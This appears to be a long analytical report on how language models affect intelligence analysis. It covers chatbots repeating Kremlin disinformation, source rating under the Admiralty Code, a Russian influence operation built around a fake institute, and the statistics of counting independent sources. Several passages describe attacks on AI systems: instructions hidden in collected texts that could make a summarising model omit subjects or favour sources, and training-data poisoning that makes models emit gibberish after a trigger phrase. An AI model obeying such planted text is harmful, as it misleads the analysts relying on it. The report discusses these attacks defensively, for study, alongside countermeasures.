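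*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, examined which sources chatbots cite on the war in Ukraine. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the think tank Demos tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian front organisation under EU sanctions. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index asked two models about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover.

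| Test | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten chatbots | 33% repeated a false claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 416, four chatbots | 5% supported a false claim; 8% cited Pravda sites |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Five languages | About 18% cited Russian state or pro-Kremlin media |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000, five models | About 17% backed the front's claims; 31% used them without naming the origin; 52% rebutted them |
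| GDI, October 2026 | 256, two models | About 70% repeated a contested or false claim |

Much of the spread comes from the questions asked. In the peer-reviewed audit, the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites came almost entirely from narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The Global Disinformation Index asked only questions of that sort. Wording also matters. The Odessa Journal reports that in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study, the share of answers citing Russian sources ranged from just over 10% for neutral questions to about 25% for manipulative ones. Chatbots do well on better-known falsehoods. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that when NPR and NewsGuard tested claims spread by China, Iran and Russia, chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

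Analysts often ask about poorly covered subjects, such as whether a particular village has changed hands, and the models did badly on these. In July 2026, Russia's defence ministry claimed to have taken Volnoye, in Ukraine. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to the ministry and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media. An analyst would find that answer useful, although the study counts it among the 70%. Mistral Large gave eight different answers to the same question, ranging from "no evidence" to a flat statement that Russia held the village. Across the whole test, when an answer included such a claim, Mistral stated it as fact 48% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude.

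Researchers disagree about whether propagandists cause this by "grooming" the models or whether it happens because better sources are lacking. Leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Moscow firm, list search engines and AI systems as targets, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is manipulating global AI chatbot ecosystems with fabricated websites* (2026). The files are evidence of intent, but such firms have reason to exaggerate their reach to their funders.

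DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) points out that planted text can also enter a model's training data, where blocking a website no longer helps. It cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make large models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. That is a simpler change than instilling a false belief about a war.

A collected text may also contain instructions for the model that reads it, sometimes where a human reader would not notice them. A model cannot always distinguish its user's instructions from those in the material, so it could be made to omit a subject or favour a source. The service can limit the damage by stripping hidden text and by restricting the summarising model to writing text.

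### What a summary leaves out

Suppose that 40 collected articles mention the fuel trucks. Thirty-six are machine rewrites of one anonymous Telegram post, three are agency stories that quote the post, and one is an interview with a port worker who saw no trucks. A model might summarise them as "Numerous local sources report fuel deliveries, though one account disagrees." Every word is defensible, but the summary omits the two most important facts, that 39 of the articles depend on one unknown person and that the port worker was there.

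Summaries can also create false balance between sources. In the peer-reviewed audit, 30 answers cited Pravda sites without supporting the false claim. Two thirds of these answers warned the reader about the claim, but the other third presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports". An analyst who reads that phrase will probably look for a middle position between a reliable source and a planted one.

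Research on automation has found that people who use automated tools sometimes accept something wrong because the tool produced it, and sometimes overlook something important because the tool did not mention it. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found both errors in experts as well as novices. Better tools can make people less careful. When the Harvard researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters a high-quality AI assistant, they put in less effort and let it decide.

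Summaries of machine-heavy collections add a third trap. An analyst who doubts one model's summary may ask another model for its own and be reassured when the two agree. If both models summarised the same ten pages and share the preference that Żatuchin measured, their agreement adds little evidence that the summaries are accurate.

### What evaluations have measured

Evidence on how well AI tools do open-source intelligence work is thin. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies. More than twenty named invented content as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system produced it, finding a rate of 4% under favourable conditions that others cannot reproduce. The field has no shared benchmark. Researchers had tested AI agents, which choose their own searches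 and tools, only on material that nobody had tried to corrupt. They had also studied collection much more than verification and reporting, the stages where planted text does its harm.

A model's results can depend on the form of the test. GPT-4o answered 91% of one set of multiple-choice cybersecurity questions correctly, against an average of 72% for human experts. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses tasks based on the daily work of analysts at a large technology company. Four models had to sort 488 articles into those worth pursuing and those to reject, find further sources and draft parts of a report. They caught most of the worthwhile articles but also accepted many that the experts had rejected. In a collection full of content-farm articles, such errors would leave analysts to read much of what the filter was supposed to remove.

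GPT-4o and o3-mini, the two general models in that test, are now far behind the best current models, and newer ones would surely score higher. But the scores would still not measure how well a system handles planted reports, because cyber analysts' ordinary reading contains few of them.

### What services are known to use

*Artificial Eyes* (2025), by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, collects Chinese military articles, patents and purchasing records. Researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army adapted one of Meta's Llama models for open-source military intelligence, but wrote in their June 2024 article that current models make up too much to be used directly. In December 2024, a state-owned research institute applied to patent a way of training a military model on intercepts, satellite data and human sources as well as open text.

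Recorded Future judges it likely that the Chinese military has bought generative AI for open-source intelligence and uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The judgement about DeepSeek depends on a contractor's claim to have supplied such a tool, and contractors have reason to exaggerate. Some Chinese researchers warn that competitors could plant fake technical documents, and others write of "false information pollution".

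The company's evidence on the United States comes second-hand from a Chinese military researcher, who wrote that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit began a programme in May 2023 to collect and analyse open-source material with generative AI. Neither country's published material shows how much of an analyst's daily reading a model has selected.

Intelligence services have another reason to run models on their own machines, even if those models are weaker. Palmieri and colleagues note that queries to a commercial cloud model pass through an outside company's computers, which exposes what the intelligence service is interested in.

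### Defences and their costs

A fixed list of sources is the easiest defence to run. When the Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers drawing on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to 1 of 34. The number that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), though 34 answers are too few to rule out a modest effect. One likely reason is that the claims had already spread to other sites. A NewsGuard researcher described in Lawfare in 2025 how false stories pass through many fringe outlets before AI systems pick them up. A list of approved sites is stricter, but it would exclude the port worker's interview if a small local site had published it.

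Removing duplicates before the summary deals with the 36 rewrites. Software groups the articles that make the same claim, passes the earliest one to the model and reports the size of the group. Comparing wording takes less computing than comparing meaning but misses more paraphrases. Comparing meaning may also merge reports from two real witnesses who saw the same trucks. An article that blends several sources, like those in Yu and colleagues' experiment, does not fit into a single group. The software therefore has to keep every article in a group for the analyst to open. The weight that a group of repeated reports should carry has to be calculated separately.

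If each sentence in a summary links to the original text, an analyst can check the summary by opening the links. Checking five links at three minutes each takes 15 minutes, which may be more time than the summary saved. A link also doesn't prove that the page supports the sentence. According to the peer-reviewed audit, chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers. Links don't always show what the model read, either. In the Global Disinformation Index's test, Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, and only one produced citations.

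Sampling by hand is the only one of these defences that shows what the filter threw away. In the example, the filter discarded 180,000 texts. An analyst can read a random 300 of them in five hours, at a minute each. If none is relevant, the share of relevant texts among all the discards is probably below 1%. That could still be as many as 1,800 texts, and a single post about trucks by the school would almost certainly not be in the sample.

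## Rating a source and what it says

After opening an original text, an analyst records how much others should trust it. NATO services do this with the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. Analysts rate the source with a letter and the information with a number, so a B2 report comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. They base both ratings on evidence that used to be hard to fake, such as years of accurate reporting, but language models have made much of it easy to fake.

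### The Admiralty Code

The labels below come from NATO's 2016 doctrine. The grounds for each rating come from a 2003 NATO standard, which describes them in more detail.

| Letter | Source | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | Tried and trusted over time |
| B | Usually reliable | Right in the past, with some doubt in particular cases |
| C | Fairly reliable | Occasional past use, enough for some confidence |
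| D | Not usually reliable | Past use, wrong more often than right |
| E | Unreliable | Past use showed that it deserves no confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | No past use |

| Number | Information | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completely credible | A source that is certainly separate from earlier ones reports the same thing |
| 2 | Probably true | Separateness is uncertain, but the quantity and quality of earlier reports make it likely |
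| 3 | Possibly true | Too little confirmation, but it fits the target's known behaviour |
| 4 | Doubtful | It tends to conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | It contradicts earlier reports or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | Nothing to compare it with |

Raters must judge the source's reliability (the letter) and the information's credibility (the number) separately. A trusted agent may pass on a rumour that contradicts everything else on file (A5), and a habitual liar may report something that others have confirmed (E1). The rating is then passed on with the report, often to an analyst who did not help choose it.

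### How people use the code

Experiments found problems with the code long before language models existed. In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace reported that raters mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. In 1978 Miron, Patten and Halpin found signs that raters let the letter guide the number, but not the reverse. A forger who earns a good letter is therefore likely to get a good number too.

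Readers also interpret the codes inconsistently. In 1975 Samet gave US Army captains two tasks. One task was to choose which of two camps an enemy was more likely to attack, based on reports with different codes, such as A3 for one camp and C1 for the other. The other task was to give a probability for each code. A captain who chose the A3 camp should also have given A3 the higher probability. In a third of cases the two answers conflicted or the probabilities were tied, and nearly every captain was inconsistent at least some of the time.

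A more recent experiment tested 74 intelligence analysts, 52 Canadian and 22 British. They saw codes such as A1, A5 and E1 and rated, from 0 to 100, how accurate, informative and trustworthy a report with that code would be, and how likely they would be to use it. Overall, the letter and the number affected the ratings almost equally. When the two conflicted, the analysts rated E1 as more accurate than A5 by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but two milder conflicts (A3 against C1, and C5 against E3) produced no clear difference in accuracy ratings. They rated the report with the better letter as more trustworthy in all three comparisons. Accuracy ratings were a more consistent predictor of whether analysts would use a report than the other ratings were.

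The analysts answered most questions twice, and their answers shifted most for fully matched codes such as A1 and E5. An earlier, smaller experiment by Mandel and colleagues found that answers shifted least for matched codes, but that result may come from how it measured error. It is therefore unclear which codes analysts read most consistently. Some analysts are more consistent than others, since those whose answers shifted on one kind of code tended to shift on the rest.

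The participants in this experiment judged codes rather than actual reports. Neither this experiment nor Samet's probability task included F or 6, the two ratings that machine text makes much more common.

### Reliability

A source's reliability letter depends on its record of accurate reporting, and a language model can build a good record quickly. It can reword news agency stories for a new website every hour, and nearly all the reworded stories will be accurate because the originals were. Within months the site may have a better record than an honest local paper.

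Suppose an honest local reporter gets 95% of stories right, while a planted site that only rewrites agency copy gets 99% right. The chance of 40 correct stories in a row is about 13% for the reporter (0.95⁴⁰) and 67% for the planted site (0.99⁴⁰). The planted site is therefore about five times as likely as the reporter to have a perfect record.

A better test counts only stories that the source published first and that analysts could later check. Suppose the reporter gets 90% of these exclusives right and a site that invents plausible ones gets 50% right. The chance of getting five out of five right is then 59% for the reporter and 3% for the site, a likelihood ratio of about 19 in the reporter's favour. A hostile intelligence service can still pass this test by feeding its site true exclusives, but that means giving away real information.

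Established sources can also become less reliable while keeping the same letter rating. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from Stanford University's security research centre, CISAC, gives examples from official bodies. Outside researchers found 26 incorrect footnotes among the 492 in a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, some of them apparently machine-made. South Africa's government withdrew a draft AI policy after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated. Most analysts would give either body an A or a B. A rating given in 2021 describes how an organisation worked then, so each rating needs a date and a review whenever the source changes how it writes.

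Throwaway accounts cause a different problem by pushing most sources into F. Suppose 1,000 posts about a port come from 800 accounts, and 700 of those accounts are less than a month old. The rater can only give those 700 an F, so a dock worker who joined to post what she saw gets the same rating as hundreds of invented people run by one operator. The letter then helps the rater distinguish only among the other 100 accounts.

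An F means that the rater does not know how reliable the source is, but a busy reader may take it as a grade below E. A few words of explanation make the rating more useful, since "F, new account, agreed to a video call" and "F, new account, no reply" justify different next steps. A rater can also record who is behind an account separately from the account's age, since a known harbour pilot with a new account is not an unknown source.

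### Credibility

A rating of 1 requires a separate source, and machine rewriting makes it hard to tell whether sources are separate. In the fuel truck example, 36 articles with different headlines all came from one Telegram post. A careful rater who traced them would not give a 1, but one who did not might still give a 2, because the grounds for that rating allow the quantity of earlier reports to make up for doubt about their independence. That was sensible when someone had to write each report, but quantity is no longer evidence when a model can produce 36 reports in a minute.

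Ratings of 3, 4 and 5 depend on how well a report fits what the target usually does. Language models usually produce likely text, so a report they invent about a navy tends to resemble earlier reports about it, with the right ships and a familiar exercise, and will usually get a 3. A true report that the navy is doing something it has never done before may get a 4 or 5.

Raters faced this problem before language models, because a well-informed forger could always write a plausible report. But most forgers did not know the navy well enough, and clumsy wording and small errors about ranks or places exposed many fabrications. A forger can now use a language model to write fluent prose and supply general background on almost any armed force.

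Details that only someone present would know are harder to fabricate. If a witness says which gate the trucks used and a satellite image shows that gate closed, the analyst has a reason to doubt the report that its style could not provide. A rater can therefore leave plausibility out of the credibility rating unless the report contains at least one checkable detail that was not already public. Under this rule, an invented but typical report moves from 3 to 6, and so do many true ones. The analyst loses some useful reports but no longer treats ordinary-sounding text as half confirmed.

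### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) exposed an operation that had manufactured a good reputation. The operation centred on the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as an expert community in Israel. Its website, registered in February 2025, offered research articles, a list of distinguished experts and a "sovereignty index" of nearly 200 countries. Šlerka's *International Burke Institute* (2026) reports that the index ranked the United States first, followed by China, Switzerland and Russia.

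ChatGPT played a smaller part in this operation than headlines suggested. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* states in its summary that the operation used ChatGPT to build the institute, but OpenAI describes a narrower use. Operators who were very likely in Russia had ChatGPT write posts and comments promoting the site, and told it to hide signs that they were Russian. The site's articles did not come from OpenAI's models. Of 36 that the company sampled, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under false authors' names. Other articles on the site seem to have been machine translated from a Slavic language. One referred to Germany's former "traffic-light" government as "the Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

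The experts were real people, but many had never heard of the institute. They included at least three current or former Council on Foreign Relations staff and Radim Polčák, a vice rector of Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. Two listed scholars, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, had died before the institute existed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). UNICEF denied being a partner. The institute also listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, neither of whom has commented publicly.

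Few people saw the promotional posts, although some connected Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. The index and several studies spread further, to reputable media and academic texts, according to Šlerka. Meta found that the operators had also tried to place fake papers by fictitious authors on real academic platforms. This matters for the source's letter rating, because analysts often trust an unfamiliar organisation when reputable ones cite it.

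The Jerusalem Post reports that the institute "strongly rejects" the claims. OpenAI also found that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but it could not determine their relationship with the operators.

### Rating one of its articles

An article on the site about migration governance, dated 21 January 2026, carried the name and photograph of Kate Howell, supposedly an expert at the Migration Policy Institute, a well-known research body in Washington. A hurried analyst who saw competent prose, a named specialist with a respected employer and an argument that fits other research might naturally rate it B2. A detector would not help, because people had written the article.

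A few quick checks change the assessment. A search for the author leads to a professor of food science at the University of Melbourne, and her photograph matches one on a conference page from 2017. A search for a sentence from the article leads to the Migration Policy Institute's site, which published the article in April 2025 under the names of Meghan Benton, Natalia Banulescu-Bogdan and Kate Hooper. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, shows nothing published on the Burke site before October 2025. An email to two or three of the listed experts would probably bring a denial within a day.

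The analyst can now give separate ratings to what had looked like one source.

| What the analyst rates | Hurried rating | After the checks |
|---|---|---|
| The Burke Institute's article | B2 | E for the institute |
| The same text, credited to its real publisher | Not considered | B2 |
| The sovereignty index | C3 | E6 |

These ratings are illustrative, but the pattern would hold for most of the 34 copied articles. The migration analysis was as sound as it had been in April 2025, but the copy credited it to someone else and gave it a false date that made it look nine months newer. The index gets a 6 because nobody outside the institute can check how its experts, some of whom were unaware of their role, arrived at the scores. Its credibility had come mostly from the genuine research around it.

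The copy could have done more harm to an analyst who already had the original on file. Two institutes and two sets of authors would have appeared to reach the same conclusion within a year, and the analyst might have raised the rating to 1 even though the second paper only repeated the first.

After OpenAI's report, the site replaced Howell's name with Hooper's. Hooper is one of the real authors, so anyone who first looked at the page after the change could not see the clearest sign of fraud. The case against the article now depends on someone having saved the earlier version.

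### American rules on sources

American intelligence products describe their sources in words, under rules from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. ODNI's 2015 directive *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) requires an endnote whenever an analyst names a source or bases a judgement on one. The endnote identifies who produced the information and when, and should refer to the most original source available. An analyst should therefore cite the Migration Policy Institute for the migration article, if someone has found the original.

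The directive also requires a source descriptor, a short account of what affects the source's quality. It can cover the source's access to the facts, motives, biases, expertise and "possible denial and deception". ODNI strongly encourages a further statement on the sources as a whole, including which of them meaningfully corroborate one another.

Analysts must keep a record of web pages and other sources that may change, normally for at least a year. In a crisis they can send out a report without full sourcing and add the missing sourcing within 30 days, so leaders may read the most urgent reports before anyone has described where the information came from.

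In December 2024 ODNI signed ICS 206-01, a more detailed standard for public and commercial information. According to Federal News Network, it replaced a 2017 version that was not public. The new standard covers citations of AI tools and calls on agencies to limit sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data. Pangea Research explains in a guide to the standard that when a data supplier did not create the information it sells, the citation should identify who did, where it is hosted and any changes made to it. This helps with a commercial feed of social media posts, although the supplier may not know who wrote them.

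An analyst has two things to disclose about AI. One is the service's own use of it, such as a model that summarised 50 reports or identified ships in a photograph. The standard covers this directly. Ervin Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a practitioner's checklist, lists the tool's name and version, its measured performance, the origin of its training data and the settings used. Analysts will often struggle to fill in the origin of the training data, because companies publish little about it.

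The other is the possibility that a machine wrote the source. Neither Zubic's checklist nor the accounts by Pangea Research and Federal News Network mention a duty to flag this. The 2015 directive does not mention it either, but its definition of a descriptor covers any factor that affects a source's credibility. An analyst who suspects that a news site is a machine rewrite can therefore say so in the descriptor, and should if a judgement depends on the site. "Possible denial and deception" would be the wrong phrase for a content farm that does not deceive anyone about the war but has never sent a reporter there. A more useful descriptor would be: "This local news site was created in 2026 and names no staff. Its text closely follows an anonymous Telegram post from the previous day and is probably a machine rewrite. There is no sign that the author saw the trucks."

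A service that translates text by machine needs to make both disclosures. A reader who later notices machine-like English in a quoted letter can tell whether the wording came from the service or the sender only if the translation tool is cited.

ODNI seems to have published no revision of either document since. In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still gave the 2015 and 2024 versions, although it records amendments to other directives up to March 2025. It also includes ICD 505, a January 2025 directive on artificial intelligence. An official told GovCIO Media, for *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, that the 2024 standard was "the first of several updates". ODNI's archived page, *Intelligence Community Directives*, has a notice that intelligence policies are under review for compliance with presidential direction.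 Agencies may also have unreleased internal guidance on machine-generated sources.

### Probabilities instead of codes

In 2019 the researchers Daniel Irwin and David Mandel argued that rating scales such as the Admiralty Code make personal judgement look methodical. They proposed that evaluators give a numerical probability that the information is accurate, and that collectors and analysts discuss this figure and revise it as new information arrives. With the reasons attached, a rating might read "35%: anonymous account, eleven days old; fits the navy's usual pattern, but that pattern is public; no photograph".

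Machine text strengthens their argument for written reasons and probabilities. Written reasons, unlike a C3, show whether the rater relied on a record that a model could have manufactured, so a later reader can discount that part of the rating. Probabilities avoid the puzzle that Samet set his captains, because nobody has to work out whether A3 is better than C1 if one report is 60% likely to be true and the other 75%. The service can also check the probabilities. If only 40% of the reports rated at 70% from new local websites turn out to be true, its raters are trusting those sites too much.

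But a service could run the same check on the existing code by counting how many of its C3 reports proved true. It would need a separate count for each kind of channel, since C3 reports from a long-standing agent and from a new website may prove true at very different rates. In either system, analysts can check only the reports whose truth eventually becomes known, and these are probably not typical.

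The code also has advantages over a probability. Allied services with different languages can exchange it without translation. A collector can use it to express confidence in a secret agent without giving reasons that could identify the agent. And a figure such as 35% can suggest more knowledge than anyone has about an eleven-day-old account, especially if someone later copies the figure into a summary without the reasons.

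Experiments do not show that using numbers would make raters more consistent. The 74 analysts answered on a scale from 0 to 100, and their answers still changed between the first and second attempts. But they were interpreting codes, not judging reports, so the result is weak evidence about how Irwin and Mandel's method would work.

The choice between the code and written reasons probably depends on time. An analyst who spent two minutes writing reasons for each of 200 reports would need six hours and 40 minutes, most of a working day. Doing so only for the ten reports on which a judgement depends would take 20 minutes. A service can keep the code for routine exchange and require a probability with reasons for those ten. It can also tighten the code with little extra work, by allowing a 1 only when the rater names the separate source and by asking for a few words after every F.

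## Counting how many independent sources there are

After rating reports one by one, an analyst has to judge how much evidence they provide together. NATO's top credibility rating requires confirmation "by other independent sources", as worded in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024). Counting reports no longer shows how many such sources there are, because several reports may be machine rewrites of the same one.

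### Why agreement can be evidence

A second report adds support only if it could have contradicted the first. Suppose a reporter writes that fuel trucks have reached a naval base, and a journalist from another paper drives there and reports seeing them too. She might have found no trucks, so her report is further evidence. A website that rewords the first article would have run the story whether or not the trucks existed, so once the analyst has the first report, the website's version has a likelihood ratio of 1.

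Two people's reports of a claim are independent if, given whether the claim is true, one person reporting it doesn't change the chance that the other will too. Independent reports can still be similar, since two people who saw the same trucks should agree. Reports have a common origin when they come from the same author, model prompt or controller.

### How reports come to share an origin

Most copying between news outlets comes from routine publishing practices. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) sampled 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher because the sample held only about 28% of the archive and so missed many matching articles. The team classified 150 matched pairs. News agency stories accounted for 52, papers with the same owner for 40, syndicated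 material for 22 and press releases for 8. Most of the rest were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages.

Intelligence services can also copy one another without knowing it, as in circular reporting. Suppose service A passes an agent's claim to service B without identifying the agent. B includes the claim in its own assessment and sends the assessment to A, which now seems to have foreign confirmation of its own agent's claim.

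One operator can run many accounts and have a model write the same claim in a different voice for each. If the operator works for an adversary, the analyst has to uncover the deception as well as correct the count of independent sources.

Honest writers who use the same model are harder to notice because each of them is a real person. Forty bloggers might give a chatbot the same agency story about a base and, without coordinating, publish forty differently worded articles that all depend on one agency reporter. If the chatbot wrongly adds that the base houses submarines, several blogs may repeat the error.

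Using different models may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a test of three leading models from different companies as judges of other models' answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The rate for rewritten news could differ.

### Six reports, worked through

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a claim is true. She watches six channels, each of which would report the claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. All six report it.

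The starting odds are 0.05 to 0.95, or 1:19. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.2 = 3. If the six reports are independent, their ratios multiply to 3⁶ = 729. The odds become 729:19, a probability of 729/748, or 97.5%.

If all six have a common origin, they appear together or not at all, so they count as one report. The odds become 3:19, a probability of about 14%.

The analyst seldom knows which case she is in. Let *c* be the probability, before any report arrives, that the six channels share an origin. Six reports can then appear in either of two ways, and the chances add up:

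$$L=\frac{(1-c)\times 0.6^6+c\times 0.6}{(1-c)\times 0.2^6+c\times 0.2}$$

With *c* at 1%, the top line is 0.0462 + 0.0060 = 0.0522 and the bottom line is 0.00006 + 0.00200 = 0.00206. The ratio is about 25, the odds are 25:19 and the probability is 57%. With *c* at 10%, the ratio is 0.1020/0.0201, or about 5, and the probability is 21%.

| Chance of a common origin, before the reports | Likelihood ratio of the six reports | Probability that the claim is true | Chance of a common origin, after the reports |
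|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 729 | 97.5% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 179 | 90% | 8% |
| 1% | 25 | 57% | 48% |
| 10% | 5 | 21% | 91% |
| 100% | 3 | 14% | 100% |

A 1% chance that the six reports share a common origin removes almost half of what they seemed to add, and a 10% chance removes more than four fifths. If the claim is false, six independent channels will all report it only 64 times in a million. With a 1% chance of a common origin, a single falsehood reaches all six about 2,000 times in a million, so almost every false claim that appears in all six channels has a common origin.

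Adding channels doesn't solve the problem. With the same 1% chance that the channels share an origin, the claim has a 66% probability of being true if she watches four channels and all four report it, but 24% if she watches ten and all ten do. Independent channels would each miss a true event 40% of the time, so all ten reporting it is a sign of a common origin. This inference wouldn't apply to an explosion in the middle of a capital, which every channel would report.

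Many reports are partly dependent, such as those of two journalists who attended the same briefing and then made their own calls. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how many independent reports such reports are equal to. In its setup, two sources issue three yes-or-no reports each, and each report is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as 3.0 independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 if the correlation is 0.6, and 1.0 if the reports are copies.

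An older formula covers measurements with normally distributed errors. If the errors in *k* measurements have pairwise correlation ρ, the measurements are worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, six measurements are worth 1.7 independent ones, and adding more never raises the total above 2.

### Iraq before 2003

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and reported that it had mobile factories for making them. After the invasion, investigators found neither. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), part of the official American inquiry, the claim about the factories depended almost entirely on one Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball.

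A foreign intelligence service questioned Curveball and passed on the results, but would not give the Americans direct access to him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's human intelligence service distributed almost 100 reports from him. Three other people supplied one report each. The October estimate attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources", which hid the fact that nearly all the reports came from one man. The Pentagon service had already warned in May 2002 that one of the other three was a fabricator, but it failed to recall his report, and analysts used it again. Another of the three withdrew his account in October 2003. The CIA recalled Curveball's own reports in May 2004.

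Because of the reports' format, analysts usually could not tell whether a series of CIA reports came from one person or several. The commission also found that daily reports on one subject feel like confirmation even when they all come from the same source. One CIA division chief recalled a foreign official's warning that Curveball might be a fabricator. He thought it "no big deal" because he assumed that other sources supported Curveball's claim.

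The WMD Commission concluded that allied services had shared information, and even analysis, without saying where it came from. This circular reporting was one reason Western services seemed unanimous about Iraq.

The claim that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger also had less evidence behind it than the number of reports suggested. The estimate relied mainly on three reports from one foreign service, and the CIA later concluded that all three were based on forged documents. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the forgery as soon as it examined the papers. They contained misspelt words and wrong official titles, and dated a meeting to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. A forger could now use a language model to correct all these errors.

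### Testing whether reports are independent

Stories published at nearly the same time used to suggest copying, and a gap of some days suggested separate reporting. A model can now reword a story within a minute, and an operator can publish the versions over a week, so a gap is weaker evidence of separate reporting. Timing can still rule out copying in one direction. If an independent archive saved one post before another appeared, the earlier post can't be a copy of the later one, though both may derive from something older.

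Analysts can still detect copying from shared phrases, but they can no longer infer from different wording that two texts are independent. Metales and colleagues edited 200 articles the way newspapers edit agency copy, removing the credit and cutting the end. Their matching software linked 92% of the edited versions to the originals. When three language models reworded the same articles, the software linked none of the 600 results to the originals.

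Rewording usually preserves content, so software can still group versions of a story by meaning. Rajendhran and colleagues had a model paraphrase outlines of documents, and 99.2% of the items in the original outlines were closer in meaning to their own paraphrase than to any other. Grouping by meaning can also combine the accounts of two real witnesses, so a match is only a reason to check whether the accounts share a source.

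A reporter who gathered information separately should have details that the earlier story lacked. Metales and colleagues measured the share of names in a later article that did not appear in an earlier, similar one. This measure distinguished model rewrites from 100 independent reports of the same events almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98–0.99). However, it recognised only 17% of the articles derived from the same source in the ordinary way, probably because journalists add their own background.

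A rewriter can also invent details. In a further test, the team planted false claims in a stream of real articles and gave phi4, a small model, only one report from each group of apparent copies. It accepted 14% of the false claims spread through plain rewrites and 34% of those spread through rewrites with invented details. A new detail is therefore evidence of independence only if the analyst can check it.

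**Shared errors.** Two honest witnesses should agree on true details, but they are unlikely to make the same unusual mistake. If six reports place the trucks at Gate 4 of a base that has three gates, they almost certainly share an origin. This test still works after heavy rewording, as long as nobody corrects the error. The error may come from a shared model or translator, so it shows only that the reports have some step in common. Differences between reports are now weaker evidence that they are independent, because Wang and colleagues found that commercial humanisers often alter numbers and names. Six different truck counts may therefore come from one text.

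**Access.** The analyst can ask what each author must have seen, heard or read, and how many people could have known it. Any resident can see trucks on a public road, but if only three officers have read a sealed order, six reports that quote it have at most three first-hand origins, however different they look.

A model can easily claim access that nobody had, so the analyst has to check the claim. In Curveball's case, images of one site showed a wall across the route that his mobile factories supposedly used. Analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up the wall to deceive them. A CIA officer who doubted Curveball argued that the supposed corroboration proved only that he had been to the site, not that he knew of any weapons work there.

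**Contact with the author.** The strongest test is still to ask the author about unpublished details that the analyst can verify, such as what stood opposite the gate. Messages alone are weak evidence, since one model can answer for six invented people. A live video call from the street or a visit by a trusted local is much harder to fake. Meeting a source can also reveal problems with the people handling him. In May 2000 an American official met Curveball and found that he spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service handling him had said he spoke none.

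Contact takes time, can endanger a witness, and is rarely possible with the author of an intercepted message. But an analyst doesn't need to reach every author. If she establishes that three of the six authors in the worked example are independent and counts the other three as copies, the ratio is 3³ = 27. The probability is then 27/46, or 59%, slightly more than she gets from all six reports with a 1% doubt.

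### Language models that count copies

An analyst might ask a language model to weigh the reports. Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims about invented people, backed by either one report or identical reprints from different outlets. With three reprints instead of one report, phi4 accepted 90% of the false claims, up from 21%, and Llama 3.2 accepted 71%, up from 6%. Telling these two models that the reprints were all one wire story made no significant difference. Both are small enough to run on an intelligence service's own computers, where it might want to process intercepts.

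Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that is now well behind the best, did respond to the note. It accepted 76% of the lies without the note and none with it. But the note hardly helped it tell truth from falsehood, because the model accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. When the researchers allowed it to answer "unsure", it correctly did so for every claim that carried the note.

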